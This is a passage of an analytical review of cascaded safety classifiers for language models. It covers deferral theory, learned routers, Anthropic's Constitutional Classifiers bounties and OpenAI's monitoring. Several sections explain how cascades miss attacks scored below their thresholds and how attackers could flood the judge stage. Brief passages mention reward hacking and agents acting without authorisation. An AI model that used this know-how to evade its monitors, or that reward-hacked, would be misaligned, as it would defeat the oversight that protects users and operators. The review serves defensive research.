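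Past a certain point, deferring more cases to Flash raised the error. In a made-up example of how this can happen, a probe is confident about 920 of 1,000 cases and unsure about the other 80.

| | Probe's errors | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 920 confident cases | 5 | 18 |
| 80 uncertain cases | 24 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 29 | 26 |

A cascade that defers only the uncertain cases makes 5 + 8 = 13 errors, half of the 26 that the judge makes alone. The probe is more reliable than the judge on the remaining cases, so deferring those too would raise the total back to 26.

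*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar turning point in a different task, detecting false statements made by language models. On three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of cases to the next model. On another type, every tested amount of deferral lowered accuracy. The first model in these cascades was the most accurate overall, so deferral sometimes helped even though the next model was weaker.

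A more expensive judge isn't always a better second stage. In the Gemini study, cascades with Flash beat those with Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though Kramár and colleagues counted Pro's reasoning as free.

### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

A judge may be no more reliable than the first stage on a case that the first stage finds difficult. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second models are right about an input x, and let c be the cost of calling the second model, on a scale where an error costs 1. Keeping the first verdict costs 1 − η₁(x) on average, while escalating costs 1 − η₂(x) + c. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

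η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

A confidence rule uses only η₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that it still matches the best rule if η₁ and η₁ − η₂ put inputs in the same order. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every input, because subtracting a constant from η₁ doesn't change the order.

They also identified three situations in which a confidence rule can fail, and tested each on images. When the second model specialised in recognising dogs, the rule sent it pictures of other things, which it handled badly. When some training labels were random, the rule wasted calls on images that neither model could classify. The third situation was distribution shift, which they created by making some classes rare in training but not in the test. In all three, small networks trained to predict when the second model would do better outperformed the confidence rule. The networks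 added little when the second model was good at everything, and one overfitted badly despite having hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

A safety cascade can run into the first two problems whenever the judge has weak spots. If neither stage can read a coded request, escalating it wastes a call to the judge. The theory also relies on η₁, the first model's true chance of being right, while a real cascade has only the model's confidence score. On a type of attack that the first stage always misses, η₁ is zero and the best rule would escalate every attempt. But if the first stage labels those attempts harmless with 99% confidence, a confidence rule escalates none of them.

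Later theory covers longer chains of models. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that a strategy is optimal for systems that can also choose which model to call next. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) shows that the best rule for several stages is an optimal stopping rule. At each stage, the system compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss from continuing and making the best choices afterwards. Like the bounds on distillation, these results are about averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, and an attacker can change that distribution.

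### Learned routers

A provider can train a separate model, called a router, to predict when the judge would help. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) defines the prediction target as the probability that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to two judges from one family, the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3.

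The router is a small network that reads the small judge's final activations, which have already been computed. It was trained on labelled examples from WildGuardMix, each marked 1 if only the large judge was right and 0 otherwise. Few examples were marked 1, so a language model wrote paraphrases to enlarge the set. When the router's score exceeds 0.5, the large judge decides.

The uncertainty-based comparison rule escalated a case when the entropy of the small judge's verdict exceeded 0.5 bits, which amounts to a band of scores from about 0.11 to 0.89. Another comparison escalated half of all cases at random. The table gives each method's average F1 score over six benchmarks and its running time on one of them, ToxicChat.

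| Method | Average F1 | Seconds on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge only | 0.672 | 33 |
| Random escalation | 0.709 | 113 |
| Uncertainty | 0.739 | 94 |
| SafeRoute | 0.755 | 75 |
| Large judge only | 0.750 | 149 |
| Perfect router | 0.824 | 185 |

SafeRoute used the large judge for about 20% of cases and matched its performance in about half the time. The perfect router consults the correct answers and runs both judges on every case, so it shows only the most that routing could achieve. On WildGuardMix, it would have raised F1 from 0.670 to 0.815 by using the large judge's verdict for 5.27% of cases.

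Much of SafeRoute's gain came from removing false alarms. On WildGuardMix responses, the small judge had 67.8% precision and 66.3% recall. SafeRoute raised precision to 84.3% but lowered recall to 64.5%, because the large judge caught only 62.1% of harmful responses. A provider that adds a second stage to catch more attacks should check that the judge has better recall on the escalated cases, since a higher F1 score does not guarantee better recall.

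Temperature scaling made uncertainty less useful for routing. Lee and colleagues measured how well each rule identified the cases that only the large judge got right. The uncertainty rule's F1 was 0.346 before scaling and 0.259 after, while SafeRoute's was 0.505. Better calibration doesn't help a small judge predict when the large one will be right, and SafeRoute can't observe this directly either. Giving the router the large judge's activations improved its accuracy but made the system slower than running the large judge on every input.

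In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a second probe to predict how much the judge would help. The second probe's target, the delegation value, is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer minus the probability the first probe assigns. They used the high-stakes task from McKenzie and colleagues, with Gemma 3 27B as the judge.

Two of their cases show why uncertainty can be a poor guide to which conversations to escalate. In one, a user asked how to damage someone's car and got an answer. The first probe confidently scored the conversation as low-stakes, so it ranked 100th for uncertainty in a batch of 128. A rule that escalated the most uncertain 20% therefore missed it, but the delegation-value probe escalated it, and the judge gave it a score of nearly 1. In the other case, the first probe correctly gave a routine wrist scan report a low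 score of 0.051. The uncertainty rule escalated the report, and the judge wrongly scored it as high-stakes.

When at most 35% of cases could be escalated, this method improved AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over the uncertainty rule. Some of that gain may come from better data, because the delegation-value probe was trained on development examples from the same datasets used in the test, while the first probe was trained only on synthetic conversations. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 such examples to a probe's training data significantly improved its performance. A fairer test would train both probes on the same examples.

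### Combining the two scores

After the judge scores a case, the cascade can either replace the first stage's score or combine the two. McKenzie and colleagues averaged them. They escalated the k% of cases closest to the median probe score and found that the cascade matched the performance of a language-model monitor with a half to a third of the compute. For example, a cascade that sent 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well as that model did alone on all of them. Even monitors weaker than the probe improved the results, which suggests that they made different mistakes than the probe.

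Escalating cases near the median worked because half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell at the boundary between the two groups. In a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is harmless. If all the harmful conversations score in the top 1%, a rule that escalates the middle 40% sends none of them to the judge. The rule also needs a whole batch of scores before it can pick any cases. Pona and colleagues set their threshold in advance, so their method can decide whether to escalate each conversation as it arrives.

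Averaging halves the effect of the judge, whether the judge is right or wrong. Suppose the first stage gives an attack a score of 0.05 and the judge gives it 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the cascade catches the attack if the judge's score replaces the first score, but misses it if the two are averaged, because the average is 0.475. Averaging is safer when the judge is unreliable. When Pona and colleagues used a judge that was worse than the probe on average, averaging limited the damage, though the cascade still spent compute on useless judge calls.

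Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) offer a more principled way to combine monitors in *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*. As McKenzie and colleagues summarise it, the framework uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to maximise recall within a budget that covers both monitoring and intervention. The lemma is a standard result in statistics. It states that, for any allowed false positive rate, the highest recall comes from flagging the cases with the largest likelihood ratio:

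how often this combination of scores occurs among harmful cases ÷ how often it occurs among harmless ones

Suppose a probe score of 0.6 with a judge score of 0.4 occurs in 2% of harmful cases and 0.01% of harmless ones, making the pair 200 times as common in harmful cases. A probe score of 0.9 with a judge score of 0.1 occurs in 1% of harmful cases and 0.1% of harmless ones, making it only 10 times as common. Averaging gives 0.5 for both pairs, although the first is much stronger evidence of harm. However, the provider has to estimate these frequencies from past cases, and a new attack may produce combinations that were rare in those cases.

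### Unfamiliar attacks

On familiar data, a classifier's confidence predicts its errors well. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a small safety classifier that was wrong in 17.2% of all cases. Its error rate fell to 5.5% when it kept only the half it was most confident about and referred the rest elsewhere.

Confidence can be much less useful when a conversation has many parts. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a study outside safety, found that escalating the least confident decisions clearly beat escalating the same share at random. But each case consisted of five decisions, and a rule that required confidence in all five kept only 5.5% of cases and had no significant advantage over random selection. A cascade that monitors long agent sessions step by step could face the same problem if it escalates a whole session whenever one step looks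 uncertain.

Unfamiliar inputs can make the rule fail even for single cases. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested an image cascade that deferred to a better model whenever the small model's confidence fell below 0.7. It deferred 50.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but only 34% to 39% of images in progressively degraded sequences, even though its accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. Its answers also changed less from one image to the next, so an operator who watched only for instability would have thought it had improved.

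Static noise caused a different failure, in which the small model's confidence no longer predicted which images it would get wrong. This happened at the mildest noise level, where the large model was still right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly found that models for satellite images made confident errors on altered inputs, and deferral could not correct these errors. A deliberate attack could do more damage, since no one chose these images to fool the cascade.

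A new attack might score near zero on the first stage even though the judge would catch it 90% of the time. A confidence threshold, whether one-sided or a band, would escalate none of the attempts, so the judge would never score them and averaging the two stages' scores would change nothing. If the attack instead scored just inside the band, the threshold rule would escalate every attempt, but averaging in the first-stage score could still overturn the judge's correct verdict.

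A learned router might escalate the attack even at a score near zero, as it did with the question about the car. But the router is also a small classifier, often reading the same activations, and it has learned only from past cases. SafeRoute offers some encouraging evidence. It was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on jailbreaks from HarmBench, and it used the large judge most often for attacks based on persuasion, where the large judge was also most needed. These were published types of attack, though, and no one had adapted them to the router. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that learned deferral rules struggled on corrupted images. In one case, lowering the penalty for deferral, which should have led to more deferrals, led to fewer.

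Random escalation is inefficient, but it can catch an attempt whatever score the classifier gives it. If the cascade sends a random 10% of all traffic to the judge, it catches 9% of the attempts. The provider could also use most of its judge capacity on high-scoring conversations and escalate a random 1% of the rest. Each low-scoring attempt would then have a 0.9% chance of being caught, and someone who made 100 of them would have about a 60% chance of being caught at least once. That could be enough to suspend the account, but usually only after some attempts had succeeded.

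Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques, including the cascade, do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains the deferral rule to withstand altered inputs and offers guarantees, but its tests covered only images.

### Flooding the expensive stage

Attackers can also try to get too many conversations escalated. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied cascades that answer questions about images, and found that users could make them call the expensive model far more often than intended while still getting good answers. A user might do this to get the expensive model's better answers at the provider's expense.

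In a safety cascade, attackers would more likely aim to exhaust the judge's capacity. Suppose the hypothetical service normally escalates 20,000 of its million daily conversations, and attackers add 50,000 harmless ones that score just above the lower threshold. Checking all 70,000 would cost 3.5 times as much. If the provider keeps the limit at 20,000 and picks among them at random, a harmful conversation that would otherwise have reached the judge has only a 29% chance of being checked. The provider could instead block the conversations that exceed the limit, but there would be 50,000 of them a day, including about 14,000 from ordinary users if the judge's cases are still picked at random.

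Pona and colleagues can guarantee with 90% confidence that escalations stay within a chosen budget, but only if live traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. A flood violates that assumption. Limiting the escalations each account can cause would help, but not against someone with thousands of accounts. Random escalation is much harder to flood, because 50,000 extra conversations, whatever they contained, would increase the number of escalations by only 5%.

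## Red teaming and production records of cascades

Attackers of a live cascade can see which attempts it blocks and adapt, which most of the tests described so far did not allow. Companies study this through red teaming, in which they invite or pay people to try to defeat a system. The most detailed public records come from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack several generations of the classifiers that guard its Claude models.

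### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples of each kind. A constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals. The team then fine-tuned one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies. The reply classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can stop it partway through.

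The attackers' goal was a universal jailbreak, one attack strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues consider these especially dangerous because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions in a row and could not check them. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answered in about the same detail as an unguarded model.

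These attackers faced an expensive prototype based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a much higher refusal rate than later versions. For deployment, the team built cheaper classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a new constitution for chemical weapons, and evaluated them with automated attacks. With the classifiers, Claude refused over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Because the two versions were tested differently, the results don't show how much robustness the cheaper one lost.

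One report in the bounty looked like a universal jailbreak but actually exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which could deliver up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier flagged a reply. A better classifier would not have prevented this. Cunningham and colleagues had similar experiences while developing the later *Constitutional Classifiers++* and recommend testing the system end to end. Testing a classifier on held-out data would not reveal such faults, because it scores only the classifier's verdicts.

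### Four systems and their costs

In the later study, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The "last-generation" system has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, as in the 2025 design. The exchange classifier replaces both with one model that reads each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage cascade uses a small language model to select exchanges for a larger one, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The production-grade system is also a cascade, but its first stage is a linear probe.

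Attackers again tried to get answers to questions about weapons, this time eight questions. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability in the table if it got answers to at least six of the eight, each scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. Language models scored the answers against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. Costs are relative to the last-generation system.

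| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

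The cascade design accounts for only part of the drop in cost from 150 to 27.8. According to Cunningham and colleagues, newer models and more efficient software cut the main classifier's cost by about two-thirds. Adding the first stage roughly halved what remained.

The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second but processed all the traffic, while the second stage processed about 10%. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. A linear probe reduces the first stage's compute to almost nothing. The production-grade system also escalated less traffic, about 5.5%, so it takes about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute.

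The production-grade system would add less than 1% to running costs if the last-generation system added about as much as the 2025 classifiers did (23.7%). This is a rough estimate because the systems guard different models.

### How much the counts can show

The vulnerability rates appear to fall steeply, from 18.7 per million queries for the last-generation system to 5.1 for the production-grade one. But counts this small vary a lot by chance. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently of one another and at a constant rate, the number they find, k, follows a Poisson distribution:

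P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k ÷ k!

Here μ is the average number of vulnerabilities they would find. A 95% interval for μ excludes values that give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. For a single vulnerability, the lower end solves 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025, and the upper end solves e^(−μ) · (1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57. Dividing both by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries. The table shows the results of the same calculation for each system.

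| System | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production grade | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

Every interval includes the range from 10 to 20, so the four systems could all have the same rate. If they did, chance would produce differences this large roughly a quarter of the time. Even the comparison between the highest and lowest rates is inconclusive. Together, the last-generation and production-grade campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities, and the production-grade system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two systems were equally robust, the production-grade system would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time.

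There is somewhat better evidence that reading replies together with prompts helps. The three newer systems, which do this, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, which doesn't. If all four were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

A provider that wants to replace a large classifier with a cascade that uses less compute would be most interested in comparing the exchange classifier (relative compute 150) with the production-grade system (3.5), but that comparison rests on only three vulnerabilities in total. The 95% interval for the ratio of their vulnerability rates runs from about 0.01 to 11, so the production-grade system could be anywhere from a hundred times harder to defeat to eleven times easier. When the production-grade system is compared with the last-generation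 one, the upper limit is 1.8. On these counts, the production-grade system is unlikely to be more than about twice as vulnerable as the last-generation one, while using 3.5% of the compute.

If the true rates are 8.8 and 5.1 per million, testers would have to send each system roughly 7.5 million queries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is nearly 40 times as many queries as the production-grade system received.

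The real uncertainty is larger still, because the attacks aren't independent. One person may find several related ones, and a single idea can lead to thousands of queries. The production-grade campaign averaged about one query every 32 seconds over an estimated 1,736 hours. At that pace, many queries were probably slight variations on earlier ones. If attackers had doubled the number of queries by sending more variations, without finding anything new, the vulnerability rate would have halved, but the system would have been no more robust.

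The count of queries also depends on the classifier under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This rule would also have excluded an attacker who evaded the classifier almost every time.

Attacks that answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail are even rarer. Attackers found four against the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the production-grade system, but at the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would yield only 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time.

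### Differences between the campaigns

Anthropic did not run the same campaign against all four systems. The guarded model changed between campaigns, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 study found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. That argument is weaker for the production-grade system. Its first stage is a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so changing the guarded model would also change the first stage.

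Anthropic changed the bounty before the two cascades were tested. Participants got free access instead of credits, and they also received practice questions and the lists used for scoring. Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

These changes could have affected the results in either direction. The scoring lists probably helped attackers, which would make the cascades look less robust than they are. But lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered six or seven questions, even though any such attack would have counted as a serious vulnerability.

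The choice of attackers may matter even more. No one in the bounty found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade on all eight questions and drew answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A low rate in a bounty therefore doesn't show that a system would withstand its most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether similar experts attacked the production-grade system with the same tools.

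The average effort per vulnerability can mislead for the same reason. The one serious vulnerability in the production-grade system appeared in a campaign of 1,736 hours, but the person who found it reported 30 hours of work. Most participants did not succeed, so the average can overstate how long an attacker with the right idea needs.

An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the guarded model less capable, leaving the attacker with poor instructions. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, using two attacks of the kind that had defeated the last-generation system. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This difference worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce the model's abilities less.

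### How the Anthropic probe learned

Cunningham and colleagues first developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They distilled it from a much larger classifier that they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange in the training set a single score. The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available exchanges, possibly because a linear probe is too simple to make use of more data. The Iris Cyber Probe, by contrast, was still improving at around a million labelled chunks.

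A single score for the whole exchange is a problem for a probe that has to decide while the model is still writing. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later asks for a weapon. The ordinary loss labels every token in that conversation "harmful", including the opening. Since the same opening is labeled "harmless" in the other conversation, the probe learns to give it a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

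The team solved this by giving most of the weight to positions where the probe's score is high. If z_t is the score at position t, the weight of that position is

w_t = e^(z_t) ÷ Σ e^(z_u)

where the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange. For example, a harmful exchange might have 90 harmless positions that score −4 and 10 harmful ones that score +4. The 90 harmless positions then have only 0.3% of the total weight, so the probe can go on scoring them as harmless at almost no cost.

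By contrast, a single false alarm produces a large loss. In a harmless exchange with one position scored +4 and 99 scored −4, the high score gets about 97% of the weight, even though the other 99 scores are right. This suits a monitor that interrupts replies, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a legitimate answer.

The scores in this formula are averages over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores +20 by accident and the 15 before it score −4, the average is −2.5, and the probe doesn't react. Averages over much shorter or longer stretches gave worse results. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

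Each change reduced the attack success rate, and the probe did best with both. It missed the fewest attacks when it read every layer of Sonnet 4, which suggests that useful information is spread through the model.

### The probe on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all by people whose exchanges were not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the extra-small text classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade, and almost as well as the small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

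The experiment doesn't show how much robustness distillation lost, because the comparison leaves out the probe's teacher. The teacher came from a larger model than either text classifier, so it may have been considerably better than both. Running the teacher on the same 7,000 exchanges, at the same refusal rate, would measure the difference.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, a difference that the shared threshold hides. WildChat consists of general conversations, so two classifiers can each refuse 0.1% of it and still refuse very different shares of chemists' harmless requests. If the team had matched the classifiers on scientific requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold for flagging and would have caught fewer attacks.

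Two features of the test make it easier than live use. The team cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result gives little evidence about very long conversations, where some of Google's probes failed badly. They also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even though the model might already have produced something harmful by then. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the true success rate of attacks could therefore be higher.

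The recorded attacks are also a static set that people made against other classifiers. The later bounty on the production-grade system is a better test in this respect, because its participants attacked a cascade whose first stage was a probe.

### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also did much better than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation.

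The benefit of averaging depends on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in their scores have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the averaged error is then

σ² · (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging does not help. Suppose harmful exchanges score two standard deviations above the threshold on average and the errors are normally distributed. Each classifier alone misses 2.3% of these exchanges. Averaging their scores lowers the miss rate to 2.0% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.0% if the correlation is 0.5.

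Cunningham and colleagues found that the two text classifiers' scores correlated more strongly with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the small text classifier. So the probe, which reads Sonnet 4's activations, seems to detect different signs of harm than the text classifiers do, although all three learned from largely the same exchanges.

The team chose the weights for each pair by minimising the attack success rate on the test set, which makes every combination look better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the pair made up of the probe and the small text classifier, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. Having only one weight to choose also limits overfitting.

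On the same recorded attacks, a cascade that ran the text classifier only when the probe's score was high did better than the text classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. But as in any cascade, the second stage cannot stop attacks that the first stage scores too low to escalate. The low correlation between the probe and the text classifier could also disappear under direct attack, because an attacker can keep searching for an input that evades both.

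The production-grade system combines the scores of escalated exchanges using almost equal weights:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

Like other cascades that average scores, this one does not let the more compute-intensive text classifier alone determine whether the system refuses. If the refusal threshold were zero and the probe scored an escalated attack at −1, the system would refuse only if the text classifier scored the attack above 1.22.

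### One month of live traffic

Anthropic ran the production-grade system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which classifiers record their verdicts without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

If the hypothetical service with a million conversations a day had the same rates, the probe would escalate 55,000 of them and the system would refuse 500, fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Only 100 of the million are harmful, so at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. The total is still far lower than the 3,800 or so refusals a day that the 2025 classifiers would have added.

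The refusal rate is an upper limit on false alarms, because every false alarm is a refusal, but it doesn't show how much harm the system missed. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations and wrongly refused 400 others would have the same refusal rate as one that caught none and wrongly refused 500.

The production-grade system also refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade (0.050% against 0.036%). A system that refuses more usually stops more attacks, so some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from a stricter threshold. The refusal rates also cover different periods, and those for the three earlier systems come from the first week after each went into use.

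### Filtering by topic

Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which looks for signs of an attack, OpenAI's checks only the subject of the content. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it.

A topic classifier has an easier task because it doesn't have to identify which biology questions are dangerous. If OpenAI changed its policy on which laboratory advice to allow, it would only have to update the second stage. A judge's mistakes about what counts as harmful wouldn't affect the first stage either, as long as the judge could recognise biology. The first stage, which processes all the traffic, therefore avoids two of the losses described earlier, those from inherited errors and from policy changes.

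However, the first stage also has to escalate harmless conversations about biology. If 3% of the hypothetical service's conversations were about biology, a good topic classifier would send about 30,000 a day to the second stage, nearly all of them from students, patients and researchers. Topic filtering would be less useful against cyberattacks, since much ordinary programming involves the same subjects. An attacker can also try to hide the subject of a request, and a request in code may hide both its subject and its intent.

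A small classifier may be well suited to a fixed question, such as whether a text is about biology. A judge that reads the policy with each case, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is most useful when the policy changes.

### Monitoring beyond user misuse

OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor AI agents inside the company. It consists of probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic and conducts red teaming. The system is meant to detect agents that act without authorisation, so its success would not show that a similar system could stop a determined human user.

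OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protections against both misuse and misaligned behaviour in deployments to outside users, combining monitoring with safeguards that block requests. Constantin reported a 20% overhead for OpenAI's new monitoring, far higher than the rough estimate of under 1% for Anthropic's probe cascade. The two systems may check for different things, so the difference in overhead doesn't show which is more efficient.

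Probes have also spread to other kinds of monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear signal inside models that accompanies this behaviour and recommends using probes to detect it in real time. An agent that cheats on a task isn't necessarily trying to evade the probe, so detecting reward hacking is a different problem from resisting someone who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

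A cascade has to block more attacks when the model it guards refuses fewer of them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model that served as a single-call judge in the Iris experiments. Its safeguards did not block work on software exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that offers Kimi K3 to the public would therefore have to rely almost entirely on its own classifiers to stop such requests. Anthropic's vulnerability rates may not apply there, because Claude models refuse some attacks without help from classifiers.

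Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, which makes activation probes easy to add. But an attacker can also run the model without a monitor, so a cascade protects only the service that uses it, however robust its classifiers are.

### What the public records leave out

Anthropic's published results don't show which stage of a cascade failed. An attack on the production-grade system could have succeeded because the first-stage probe didn't escalate it, because the text classifier judged it harmless, or because one score outweighed the other. These failures need different repairs. Anthropic could look for the cause by running the text classifier on every attack that got through. If the classifier would have caught most of them, the probe would be responsible for most of the loss of robustness.

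One serious vulnerability is too few for this analysis, but a campaign of 198,000 queries probably produced many smaller successes. An attack that gets answers to two of the eight questions doesn't count as a serious vulnerability, even though it shows that the classifiers missed something. Publishing how many answers each attack got would give researchers a much larger sample and reveal very little about the attacks.

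Cunningham and colleagues report how much live traffic the system escalated and refused, but not how many of the refusals were correct or how many harmful exchanges passed. People could check the refusals by reviewing a few hundred of them. Estimating how many harmful exchanges passed would take a random audit of the conversations that the system let through, with the large samples described earlier. The month of shadow deployment also can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked, since the system never blocked them.

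Expert testing is the least documented part of the record. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI for red teaming various versions of their system, but they give no separate results for any of the three organizations. They also don't say how many experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, or how long it took them.

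Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their training method to keep the system secure. Publishing exact thresholds or working attacks would also help attackers, but publishing how many experts tested a system, how long they spent and what share succeeded would help them much less.
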